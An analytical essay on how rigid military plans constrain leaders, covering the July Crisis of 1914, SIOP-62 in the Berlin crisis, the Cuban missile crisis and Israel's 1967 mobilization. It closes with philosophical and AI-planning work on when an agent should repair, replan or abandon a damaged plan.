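Levy takes a position between Taylor and Herwig. Revisiting a study he published more than a decade earlier, he concludes that war was already likely when Princip shot Franz Ferdinand, given the balance of power, the alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems. Leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but not much, and it shrank as the crisis went on.

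Levy measures leaders' room for choice by how much they would have risked by using it. On 5 July Wilhelm could have told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany would support only a limited punishment of Serbia. Austria-Hungary would have been disappointed, but no army had moved and no government had publicly staked its reputation. By 28 July Austria-Hungary had declared war, and restraining it meant asking an ally to back down publicly. On 31 July Germany could still have held back, but Russia was mobilizing, and each day of waiting left Moltke less of the time he needed in the west. A leader could have said no on any of these dates, but each time a refusal would have put more of his country's interests at risk.

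This explains how Herwig can be right that the monarchs could refuse, even though the generals were also right that refusing had become dangerous. The war plans did little to limit anyone in the first three weeks of July, while Vienna was deciding when to act. They began to matter at the end of the month, when leaders had already used up the easier ways out of the crisis.

If the leaders' interests made war likely from the start, as Levy's account suggests, then some of what looks like leaders running out of options was governments carrying out their policies. Calling this lock-in requires evidence that a leader wanted to turn back. That evidence is good for Nicholas on 29 July and for Wilhelm on 28 July and 1 August, fairly good for Bethmann in the early hours of 30 July, and poor for Conrad.

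### Commitment as a state of mind

In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney offer an explanation that does not depend on railways. They ask why states tend to fear one another and assume the worst in peacetime, yet both sides are often confident of winning on the eve of war. If fear governed states throughout, at least one side should become more cautious as the fighting approached.

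Johnson and Tierney base their answer on experimental psychology. Before making a decision, people tend to be in a *deliberative* mindset and compare the costs and benefits of several options fairly impartially. Once they have decided, they switch to an *implemental* mindset and concentrate on carrying the decision out. They pay less attention to information that might reopen the question, overestimate how much control they have and become more optimistic. The theory is named after the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, after which he could not easily avoid a civil war.

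An experiment by the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney, published in 1989, shows the effect on a small scale. They asked some participants to think over a personal decision they had not yet made, and others to plan the steps of a project they had already chosen. Everyone then tried to work out how much pressing a button controlled a light, though the button had no effect on it. When the light came on often, the people who had been planning rated their own control higher than those who had been deliberating did.

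Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders make the same switch when they come to believe that war is imminent. The switch can happen before a shot is fired or war is declared, and it makes war more likely, because confident leaders demand more and are less willing to compromise. Such a government would be locked in by the definition's third route. It has time to change course and could bear the consequences, but it has stopped considering whether to do so, and a second set of railway timetables would not help because nobody would ask for it.

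Some of the behaviour in the July Crisis fits this. Conrad had decided to attack Serbia, and on 31 July he kept giving the Balkan trains priority despite news from Russia that should have made him stop. Moltke treated Lichnowsky's telegram on 1 August as a threat to his deployment and hardly considered what British neutrality might be worth.

Other behaviour fits badly with the idea that leaders stop reconsidering and grow confident once they commit to war. Wilhelm signed the mobilization order and then reopened the whole question that evening, and Nicholas cancelled a general mobilization that he had already approved. Confidence did not always follow commitment, either. On 4 August, with Germany at war, Falkenhayn said that it had been beautiful "even if we go under". Bethmann had called the war a "leap into the dark" in mid-July, when he still had time to avoid it. Neither man sounds as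 if he expected an easy victory. Wilhelm's promise of a short war is poor evidence of what he believed, because he was speaking to soldiers leaving for the front.

The timing of the optimism could in principle separate Johnson and Tierney's theory from Van Evera's. The cult of the offensive predicts confidence in attack for years before the crisis, while Johnson and Tierney predict a rise within days of the decision. Joffre and his colleagues already held their views by 1912, so the switch of mindset cannot have created them. It may have strengthened them in July, but showing this would require private estimates by the same person before and after he decided, and such records are sparse for most of the men of 1914. The laboratory effect is also modest and was found in people with little at stake. The theory probably explains some of Conrad's and Moltke's stubbornness, but very little about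 the monarchs.

### What removing each constraint would have changed

A more direct way to judge the plans is to imagine removing one constraint at a time while leaving the people, alliances and fears as they were. The results need caution because, as the historian Paul Kennedy remarked, the war offers enough data to suit "any a priori hypothesis" (quoted in Levy and Vasquez, *The Outbreak of the First World War*). The most useful evidence is what leaders did or said before they knew how the crisis would end.

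If Russia had been able to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone without spoiling a later general mobilization, Nicholas would very probably have stopped there, since he had already cancelled the general order once. Germany was less likely to hold back. In his letter to Bethmann of 29 July, Moltke predicted that a Russian mobilization in the south would force Austria-Hungary to mobilize its whole army, that the two would clash, and that Germany would have to help its ally. On 30 July, before he had heard of Russia's general order, he urged Vienna to mobilize. That evening Bethmann promised the generals a decision by noon the next day on whether to declare a state of imminent danger of war.

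Bethmann might still have refused them. He wanted Russia to appear the aggressor, and an openly announced partial mobilization would have been less convincing to German socialists than a secret general one. Falkenhayn also thought Germany had two or three days to spare. But Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a "Halt in Belgrade" in that time, and on 31 July its ministers decided to continue the war against Serbia. Partial mobilization would most likely have gained a few days, with a small chance of something better.

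If the General Staff had kept its eastern deployment plan up to date, Moltke could not have told Wilhelm on 1 August that a march to the east was impossible, and Wilhelm might well have ordered it. Germany would still have been at war with Russia, and France would probably have joined in. French leaders feared facing Germany alone one day, and they could not expect Russian help later if they abandoned Russia in 1914.

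Britain's position would have changed much more. Without an invasion of Belgium, Grey would have found it far harder to win over a divided cabinet. Herwig says Britain was motivated by fear that a victorious Germany would control ports on the Channel and the Atlantic coast, and a German army defending its own western border would not have immediately threatened those ports. The eastern plan would therefore probably have led to a continental war that Britain entered later or not at all.

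That result depends on what German leaders wanted. If Lieber is right that they sought to dominate Europe, they might have ignored the eastern plan and attacked France anyway. Wilhelm's delight at Lichnowsky's telegram suggests that he, at least, would have accepted a smaller war.

If the army had not needed to capture Liège at once, Germany could have mobilized for several days without invading anyone. On 1 August Nicholas accepted that Germany had to mobilize, but asked Wilhelm to guarantee that its measures "do not mean war" and that the two would keep negotiating. Wilhelm could not honestly give that guarantee under Moltke's plan.

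Germany would also have had less reason to declare war on Russia that evening. It planned no early offensive in the east, so the declaration brought it no military advantage, and Falkenhayn and Tirpitz both thought it premature. The British proposals for keeping the peace among mobilized armies had no chance given the actual German plan, but would have had some chance with a different one.

The pause could not have lasted long. Russia needed only about two weeks to mobilize, and Moltke would have objected to every day that let Russia catch up. If Germany still meant to attack through Belgium afterwards, Britain would have had the same reason to fight. But of the three changes, this one would have given the most time to leaders who wanted to turn back. Austria-Hungary could not attack Serbia in force until 12 August, so diplomats would have had perhaps a week to find terms before either army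 had to move.

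## Rigid plans in the Berlin, Cuban and Middle East crises of the 1960s

In July 1914 Bethmann seems to have learned about the attack on Liège with about a day left to act. Leaders in three crises of the 1960s had more time, and only the last of these crises, in 1967, ended in war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President John F. Kennedy learned that the United States had only one plan for nuclear war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, his armed forces continued routines he did not know about. In 1967 Israel called up its reservists and kept them waiting for more than two weeks while the cost mounted.

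### Berlin 1961: one plan for nuclear war

West Berlin was a Western enclave inside communist East Germany. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, set a December deadline for a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city", as Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. If the Soviets cut off access to the city, American plans called for a series of increasingly large ground operations. If those failed, the next step was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62.

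The plan was meant to coordinate nuclear strikes by separate commands. In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, was due to strike about half of the targets in a nuclear war, and other commands the rest. Several commands often wanted to strike the same target, and one crew's bomb could destroy another crew's aircraft. A joint staff in Omaha under General Thomas Power therefore cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729, grouped them around 1,060 aiming points and worked out a common timetable. These details come from *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that Kennedy received on 13 September 1961, which Sagan (1987) published in *SIOP-62*.

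Estimates from June 1961, published in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), indicated that a full attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population and 16 per cent of China's. China was a target even if it stayed out of the war. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the planners had assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had approved the targeting policy, reportedly said that the result frightened the devil out of him.

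Kennedy had fourteen options, which differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. Option 1 would launch the 1,004 bombers and missiles that were always on alert, carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 14 would launch all 2,244, carrying 3,267 weapons, after at least fourteen hours' notice. A president could withhold strikes on most targets in Eastern Europe or order the forces to spare a category such as cities. But the Joint Chiefs warned Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that once he gave the order there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework".

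Some of this rigidity was technical, like the kind Straub described in Vienna. The first bombers were to destroy the air defences along a corridor so that later ones could fly through it, and skipping the early targets would have exposed the later crews. The Joint Chiefs also doubted that the Soviets could tell a limited attack from a total one. About 800 of the 1,000 or so aiming points were military, but many of these were close to cities, and fallout would have killed millions anyway.

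The American chiefs had another reason to want a simple plan, which was that a Soviet attack might destroy headquarters and communications and leave no president to choose. Surviving crews would then need to know what to do without asking, and a long list of options could leave them unsure which one applied. Moltke's staff had given up alternatives for different reasons, to save time and, if Waldersee is right, to keep politicians out.

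### The search for a smaller attack

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, criticized the plan in a memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). He asked whether it was appropriate to respond to the defeat of three divisions on the German border by killing more than a third of the Soviet population, the expected result of using the alert force alone. He was also certain that the Soviets would retaliate, because an attack on that scale would give them warning.

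Kaysen worried about false alarms too. Bombers needed about six hours to reach the line they could not cross without a further order. If Kennedy launched them by mistake and recalled them at the line, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. By then another 22 per cent of the force would have left. Kaysen feared that leaders who had launched the bombers would be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false, because turning back would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis. This problem combined technical rigidity with strategic pressure, and Dobrorolsky's colleagues had made a similar argument against partial mobilization.

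Kaysen's alternative was a surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Forty-one bombers could cover these, with 21 hitting two neighbouring targets each and 20 hitting one each. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the bombers on the way, which raised the number needed to 55. He estimated that the raid might kill between 500,000 and one million people.

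Kaysen openly acknowledged that the plan was largely untested. The bombers had to cross the Soviet border undetected at low altitude, and nobody knew exactly where all the missiles were. If even a few Soviet weapons reached New York and Chicago, between 5 and 13 million Americans could die. A president with such a plan might also have been more tempted to start a nuclear war than one with only SIOP-62. According to the description of *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), he replied to critics that he and his colleagues had never urged anyone to carry out the raid.

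Kennedy followed this up through his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor (no relation to the historian), who sent Power a list of questions through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer. The list survives in Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. It included whether the president could stop the attack at any time if he heard that the enemy had surrendered, whether whole areas could be left out, and what would happen after a false alarm. Bethmann could have put similar questions to Moltke in December 1912.

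The answers were disappointing. The short record of Kennedy's 20 September meeting with Power, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, is mostly about intelligence. Power thought the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was at its greatest and advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. On 11 October, Lemnitzer responded to Kaysen's memorandum by saying that SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan. He accepted the case for flexibility but argued that American forces might not survive an attack and so might have to be used quickly. Burr concludes that Kennedy was left with no military alternative to the massive attack.

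The next plan, SIOP-63, took about a year to prepare. In August 1961 the Joint Chiefs agreed that it should allow a president to spare China and Eastern Europe, and they issued their final guidance in October. A team briefed Kennedy on the finished plan in September 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Each option still involved a massive use of nuclear weapons.

Kennedy could not change the plan in time, so he tried to avoid needing it. White House staff worked on a series of smaller steps that might settle the Berlin dispute without general war. He and Khrushchev were also exchanging private letters, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Soviet weakness may have helped. A new intelligence estimate in September put the Soviet Union's long-range missile launchers at only 10 to 25, though Air Force intelligence thought there were about 50. The lower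 figure made a surprise attack seem less likely and gave Kennedy less reason to hurry.

He had feared moving second. On 27 July he told the chiefs that the critical point was to use nuclear weapons before the Soviets did, and asked whether he could make that decision without the Soviets noticing. But he knew that striking first would not save American cities. The Joint Chiefs had estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet strategic force. In the worked example of two states that must strike or wait, this means that moving first brings a small advantage but any war brings a catastrophic loss, so waiting is better unless the other side is almost certain to attack.

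### Cuba 1962: routines that carried on

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The political scientist Graham Allison made the Cuban missile crisis the standard example of how organizations shape policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that a government is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors", not a single rational decision-maker. He explained the blockade in three ways. In the first, Kennedy weighs the threat and picks the best response. In the third, the blockade results from bargaining among officials with different interests. The second, his *organizational process*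 model, bears most directly on rigid plans.

In that model, large organizations can act only through standard procedures, because thousands of people cannot coordinate anything complicated that they have not rehearsed. Leaders choose from a short list of existing programmes and can adjust them a little, but the organization carries them out in its usual way. Allison applied the same reasoning to 1914, writing that if the Tsar had understood what general mobilization would set off, he would have realized that he had chosen war.

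Allison found several examples in the missile crisis. Soviet crews laid out their sites in the pattern they used at home and barely camouflaged them, which helped American analysts recognize them in photographs. The US Air Force told Kennedy that an air strike would have to be very large and still might not destroy every missile. It based this partly on a manual that classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later established that moving them would take days. Allison also reported that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, but the Navy left it where it was.

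Later studies of the naval records have disputed the story about the line. Allison wrote before the government released most of the documents and the tapes of Kennedy's meetings, which overturned much of what Kennedy's admirers had written, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book, which Philip Zelikow co-wrote, and found that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

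Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". One problem is that routines can widen a leader's choices as well as narrow them. The Navy could set up a blockade within days because it had rehearsed the parts, and without those routines Kennedy might have had to choose between an air strike and doing nothing. The organizational model is also hard to disprove, because when a service carries out an order exactly, the order may have matched its habits.

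Sagan's later book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. He looked for things the armed forces did during the crisis without the president's knowledge. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews were putting nuclear warheads on missiles as part of a general alert. One missile there was already due for a test flight, and nobody cancelled the test. The crew launched the missile over the Pacific on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without the knowledge of leaders in Washington.

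Opinions differ on how dangerous this was. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Michael Krepon points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite that could have detected the launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats it as more dangerous, because Soviet observers had probably noticed warheads being fitted to the other missiles and could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. The Soviet government did not react.

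The next day an American U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, which were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert, went up to protect it. Nobody had planned to send nuclear-armed aircraft towards Soviet fighters, but the alert procedures and the sampling flight together had that result. According to HistoryNet, such moments were the real danger of the crisis, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces.

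The test launch shows organizational rigidity with almost no technical rigidity. One telephone call would have stopped the missile, but no one in Washington knew that one was needed. Conrad had the opposite problem on 1 August 1914, because he knew about every train but believed he could not turn them round.

When Kennedy knew about a plan, he could stop it. He and his advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Cuba, the Air Force would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought one down and killed the pilot. Kennedy held back the reprisal and waited for an answer to his latest offer. He lost little by waiting, because the same aircraft could attack a day later.

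### Israel's mobilization in 1967

Israel had a small standing army and relied on its reservists, much as the continental powers had in 1914. It needed two to three days to mobilize about a quarter of a million people from a population of some 2.7 million. Egypt had a larger standing army. In mid-May 1967 it moved troops into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's border, and expelled the United Nations force stationed there. On the night of 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran, the route to Israel's southern port, to Israeli ships. Israel had said since 1957 that it would treat such a closure as grounds for war.

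Israel began calling up reservists on 16 May and had most of them in uniform within about a week. The call-up took perhaps a fifth of the workforce from their jobs. The army also took lorries and buses, so goods piled up, and schoolchildren helped to deliver the post. Egypt's soldiers could have stayed in Sinai for months without emptying the country's factories. If nothing changed, Israel would eventually have had to send its reservists home, and would then have needed two or three days to bring them back in an emergency.

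This pressure was strategic, and it built more slowly than in 1914. Israel's mobilization did not include an attack on a neighbour within days, so its army could wait on its own side of the border. The ministers also understood what they had ordered. Levi Eshkol, the prime minister, was also defence minister until 1 June and heard regularly from the generals, most of whom wanted to attack. On 23 May the cabinet gave American diplomacy more time. On 28 May it split evenly over going to war and decided to wait again. That evening the generals angrily told Eshkol that Israel was losing its advantage by waiting.

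A rough calculation shows why economic strain alone probably did not decide whether Israel went to war. Suppose a war would do Israel 100 units of harm and each further week of mobilization would do 2. If a war next week would be no worse than a war today, waiting is worthwhile when diplomacy has more than a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in that week. If delay would raise the harm from war to 120, the necessary chance rises to about 18 per cent. Doubling the weekly harm from mobilization to 4 then raises it only to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but as long as a week of lost work does far less harm than a war, the fear of a worse war later will usually matter more than the economic strain.

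That fear grew quickly. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt and put its own army under an Egyptian general, which threatened Israel with a war on a second long border. Few countries had volunteered for the international fleet that the United States proposed to send through the straits. Early in June the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington convinced that the Americans would not try hard to stop an attack. Moshe Dayan, who favoured war, became defence minister on 1 June, and on 4 June the cabinet voted to attack.

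The military plan gave Israel a strong reason to move first. The air force had rehearsed a surprise attack on Egypt's airfields for years and sent nearly all its combat aircraft on the morning of 5 June, keeping only about a dozen to defend the country. They destroyed some 300 Egyptian aircraft that day, most of them on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days. Israel's generals, unlike those of 1914, did not overestimate what a first strike could achieve.

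They may still have overestimated the danger of waiting. Nasser had reportedly called off an Egyptian attack planned for 27 May, after American and Soviet warnings. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff, said the following year that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet on the eve of the war, later called it a war Israel had chosen. Mattityahu Peled, the general responsible for supplies, told ministers on 2 June that the Egyptian army would not be ready for a long time, and gave this as a reason for a preventive attack.

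Israel's economy could not sustain mobilization indefinitely, but the cabinet attacked before the strain forced it to. Israel was already in a recession, so some reservists had been unemployed when they were called up. The army let several thousand of them go home on leave the weekend before the war, partly to mislead Egypt, and it could have extended the wait by rotating more. The closed straits, the pact with Jordan, doubts about American help and the prospect of a quick victory better explain why the cabinet chose 5 June.

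### Why leaders could overrule some plans

| Crisis | Main form of lock-in | Time for the leaders to decide | What they overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Technical, strategic and organizational | Four days from Russia's general mobilization to the attack on Liège | The advance into Luxembourg, for one evening |
| Berlin, 1961 | Technical, with some strategic pressure | About four months | Nothing, since SIOP-62 stayed in force |
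| Cuba, 1962 | Organizational | Thirteen days | The agreed reprisal for a lost U-2 |
| Israel, 1967 | Strategic | About three weeks | The generals' demands to attack in late May |

Time helped, but leaders also needed a point at which they could halt their forces. Kennedy could hold the blockade in place while he exchanged messages with Khrushchev, and Israel could keep its army in its camps. Moltke's plan had no such point between the mobilization order and the invasion of Belgium. SIOP-62 might not have had one either once the bombers crossed their control line, so it mattered that the crisis ended before Kennedy had to launch them.

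Kennedy also had people outside the armed forces who could read a war plan and argue with it. Kaysen, who had access to secret papers and no military career to protect, found the main weaknesses of SIOP-62 in about a month. On 1 August 1914 Wilhelm suspected that Moltke was wrong about the trains but had nobody to ask. An outside critic could not, however, rewrite SIOP-62. The Omaha staff needed about a year to do that, much as the Russian staff had needed two years to turn its 1910 plan into the 1912 one.

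Leaders' expectations of the war probably mattered as much as the flexibility of their plans or the time they had to think. After a briefing on nuclear war, Kennedy turned to his secretary of state and said, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. A president who saw his own plan as a catastrophe had good reason to look for another way out, however few options the plan gave him. Israel's ministers had a flexible army and weeks to think, but their generals also expected, correctly, that their plan would win.

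None of the three crises meets Levy's conditions for blaming a war on a military routine, which require that leaders wanted something else and that the plan prevented it. The routines of 1961 and 1962 did not lead to war, and on 4 June 1967 the Israeli cabinet chose the attack that its air force carried out. But three crises are a small sample, and the two that ended without war both involved nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of better control over the plans from the effect of greater fear of war.

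## When it is rational to keep a damaged plan

By the autumn of 1961 Kennedy was locked in to SIOP-62, his only plan for nuclear war. He knew its faults, but he might have had to fight over Berlin before a new plan was ready, so it is hard to say what else he should have done. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied when it is rational to keep a damaged plan. They were thinking mostly of travellers and robots, but their reasoning also helps to judge how much of the general staffs' stubbornness in 1914 was justified.

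### Why planners commit at all

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people make plans when they could decide everything at the last moment. One reason is that thinking takes time, so settling some things early leaves less to work out later. The other is that plans help people coordinate. Once Bratman has decided to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his wife can plan to meet him. He also knows he needs a way to get to the airport. Because he is seeing a friend that afternoon, he can ignore the afternoon limousine and choose between a cab and a bus.

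A plan is of little use if the planner keeps reopening it, so a planner has to set aside some new information. Suppose a woman arrives at a theatre to see a play and learns that a string quartet is performing nearby. She might prefer the quartet if she stopped to think, but thinking takes time, and she may have arranged the rest of her evening around the play. If the quartet is only slightly better, she can reasonably go to the play without reconsidering. It can therefore be rational to carry out a plan that one would rationally have dropped after reconsidering it.

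People seldom calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile, because the calculation takes thought too. They rely on habit, and Bratman judges a habit by its long-run results. But he holds that when a change would obviously be worth the trouble, a reasonable person reconsiders, unless she has grounds to distrust her own judgement.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and an override lets the agent consider a few of them anyway. Their example is Rosie, a robot that plans to fix a computer terminal by replacing its screen tube. If she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering saves an expensive part. If she finds that she could repair the old tube, comparing repair with replacement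 might take longer than replacing it. A more sensitive override catches more cases like the first, but it also wastes time on more cases like the second.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes. New holes keep appearing, so the one the agent is heading for may stop being the best choice. A *cautious* agent reconsidered at every tick, a *bold* agent reconsidered only after finishing what it was doing, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

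The point at which caution becomes worthwhile should also depend on how long planning takes. If one round of planning takes as long as one move, an agent that plans before every move spends half its time planning. An agent that plans instantly loses no time by reconsidering, so it hardly needs a filter.

Reconsidering at fixed intervals is a crude policy because it ignores how much a new option is worth. An agent on its way to a five-point hole can ignore a two-point hole but should probably stop for one worth twenty. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option looks good enough on some measure that it can check with almost no effort. Lichnowsky's telegram of 1 August 1914 would have passed that test, because it was obvious, even without studying railway timetables, that British and French neutrality would be worth a great deal to Germany.

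### Repair, replanning and giving up

A planner that does reconsider still has to decide how much to change. *Repair* means patching a broken plan while keeping most of it, and *replanning* means making a new one from scratch. If a traveller's flight is cancelled, she can repair her trip by booking a later flight and keeping the hotel, or replan by working out the whole trip again.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, compares repairing a plan and replanning with giving up the goal. Tewari works at an investment firm, but readers can check his main results themselves because they follow from a few lines of algebra. He also used a program to check the basic model in 1.6 million cases and found no exceptions. This supports the algebra but cannot show that real plans behave like those in the model.

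Let *V* be the value of the best plan still available after the damage, and *W* the value of giving up, for instance by handing the problem to someone else. The *stability price* is the loss each changed step causes to others who relied on it, such as a hotel that has held a room. A step counts as changed if the new plan drops or adds it.

| Response | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Repair | *V* − quality loss − repair cost − (stability price × steps that repair changes) |
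| Replan | *V* − replanning cost − (stability price × steps that replanning changes) |
| Give up | *W* |

The planner repairs the damaged plan, makes a new one or gives up, depending on which is worth most. Tewari assumes that deeper damage takes more effort to repair and leaves a worse plan, while making a new plan takes the same effort however bad the damage is. Repair is therefore better for light damage, until the damage passes some threshold and replanning becomes better. If a new plan would be worth less than giving up, the planner keeps repairing the old one for as long as that is worthwhile, then gives up.

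Some evidence supports the assumption that repair changes much less than replanning. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, disrupted travel itineraries by making flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases with one disruption, a repair program either fixed the trip or correctly reported that no fix existed 96.8 per cent of the time. The best replanner succeeded in 97.0 per cent, one more case, but its new itineraries changed 6.6 items on average, while the repairs changed one. When several bookings failed together, replanning succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and repair in 89 per cent. These results fit Tewari's threshold, but only loosely, because the harder cases used different trips and the replanner had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary.

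### How far the damage spreads

Tewari measures damage by how much of the plan the planner has to check again. When a step breaks, the planner has to recheck it and every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. Let *n* be the number of steps and *R* the number of ordered pairs in which one step depends on another in either way. If each step is equally likely to break, one broken step means rechecking 1 + *R*/*n* steps on average. The 1 counts the broken step itself. Adding up every step's dependants counts each pair once and gives *R*, so a step has *R*/*n* dependants on average.

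In a single chain of forty steps, the first step has 39 dependants, the second has 38, and so on down to zero, which makes 780 dependent pairs. Counting the failed step itself, one failure puts an average of 1 + 780/40, or 20.5, steps in doubt, about half the plan. Four separate chains of ten steps have 45 pairs each, or 180 in total, and the average falls to 5.5. No forty-step plan can have a higher average than the single chain, because two steps cannot each depend on the other.

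These figures are upper limits. A locomotive breakdown does little harm if another locomotive can pull the same train at the same hour, because the train still arrives in time for the later steps of the plan.

A plan can also have a low average and still have a serious weak point. Suppose 39 steps all depend on one opening step but not on one another. *R* is then 39 and the average is just under 2, yet losing the opening step puts all 40 in doubt. Accidents may strike more or less at random, but an enemy looks for the step that matters most. Moltke's plan had such a weak point in the railways at Liège.

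### When to keep the worse plan

The stability price at which repair and replanning are equally good comes from setting their values equal. *V* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

threshold price = (quality loss + repair cost − replanning cost) ÷ (extra steps that replanning changes)

If the actual penalty for changing the original plan is above this threshold, the planner should keep the repaired plan, even though a new one would be better if the penalty were ignored.

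Suppose a patched plan is 6 units worse than a fresh one, and that patching and replanning each take effort worth 1 unit. The patch drops four steps and adds four. The fresh plan drops sixteen and adds sixteen, so it changes 24 more steps than the patch. Patching is better if other people lose more than a threshold of (6 + 1 − 1)/24, or 0.25, units per changed step. If they lose 0.1 units per step, the fresh plan gains 6 units and they lose an extra 2.4, so the planner should replan. If they lose 0.5 units per step, their extra loss is 12, so the planner should patch.

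Now suppose that replanning costs 10. The top line becomes 6 + 1 − 10 = −3, so the threshold is negative. Patching is the better choice even without counting anyone else's interests, so the planner keeps the old plan at any stability price.

Tewari's illustrative figures for a thirty-step plan show how strongly the stability price can affect the choice between repair and replanning. If changing steps disrupts nobody, replanning is better once about a third of the plan is in doubt. At a stability price of 0.25, replanning is better only once about 65 per cent is in doubt. Above roughly 0.67, repair is better however much of the plan is in doubt, which Tewari calls stability lock-in. A planner in that position may know of a better plan and have time to adopt it, but switching would disrupt the people around it too much.

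### When replanning is free

If the replanning cost is zero, the threshold in the worked example is 7/24, or about 0.29. In Tewari's model, only other parties' reliance then justifies keeping a patched plan that is worse than a fresh one, because a planner nobody relies on has a stability price of zero. Money already spent makes no difference, because *V* includes only what the planner can still gain, and a fresh plan can use a ticket the traveller has already bought.

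An AI system that can write a new plan in seconds comes close to this case. Tewari expects planners that can replan easily to discard their plans at almost every disturbance unless their designers add a penalty for each change. Such a system would keep an old plan because people, programs or other instances had arranged their own work around it.

The algebra is right, but "free" replanning has to mean replanning that carries no risk of failure, as well as taking no effort. In an appendix, Tewari considers a fresh plan that might fail. Suppose a working plan is worth 40, giving up is worth 20, and a fresh plan has a 60 per cent chance of working. The fresh plan is worth 32 on average, while a patch that is certain to work is worth 40 − 6 − 1, or 33. The planner should therefore keep the patch, even if replanning takes no effort and nobody else depends on the plan.

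A new plan also needs checking. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) point out that a planner with an incomplete picture of the world may need extra simulation or computation to make up for what it doesn't know. An army that could write a timetable in an hour might still need weeks to find out that some platforms were too short. Cariani doubts that thinking will always take little effort, because some plans, such as one for finishing a half-written script, have no fixed list of options to search.

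Talamadupula and colleagues also tested planners in a simulated warehouse and found that minimizing the number of changed steps is a poor substitute for keeping promises. This is a problem for any rule that puts a fixed penalty on each changed step. A staff could reschedule a hundred trains by an hour without letting anyone down, but Moltke could upset Conrad's whole campaign by withdrawing one promised attack.

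### Plans that take repeated damage

Plans often suffer many small shocks instead of one large one. In a longer version of Tewari's model, a planner can also leave the plan unchanged, and this is often the best choice because every revision carries a penalty. In a two-period case where the penalty is 10 and a new shock arrives before the second period with probability *p*, the planner should tolerate a loss of up to 10/(2 − *p*) per period. The limit is 5 if no shock is coming, because the planner would suffer the loss twice, and rises to 10 if a shock is certain, because the shock would undo the revision anyway.

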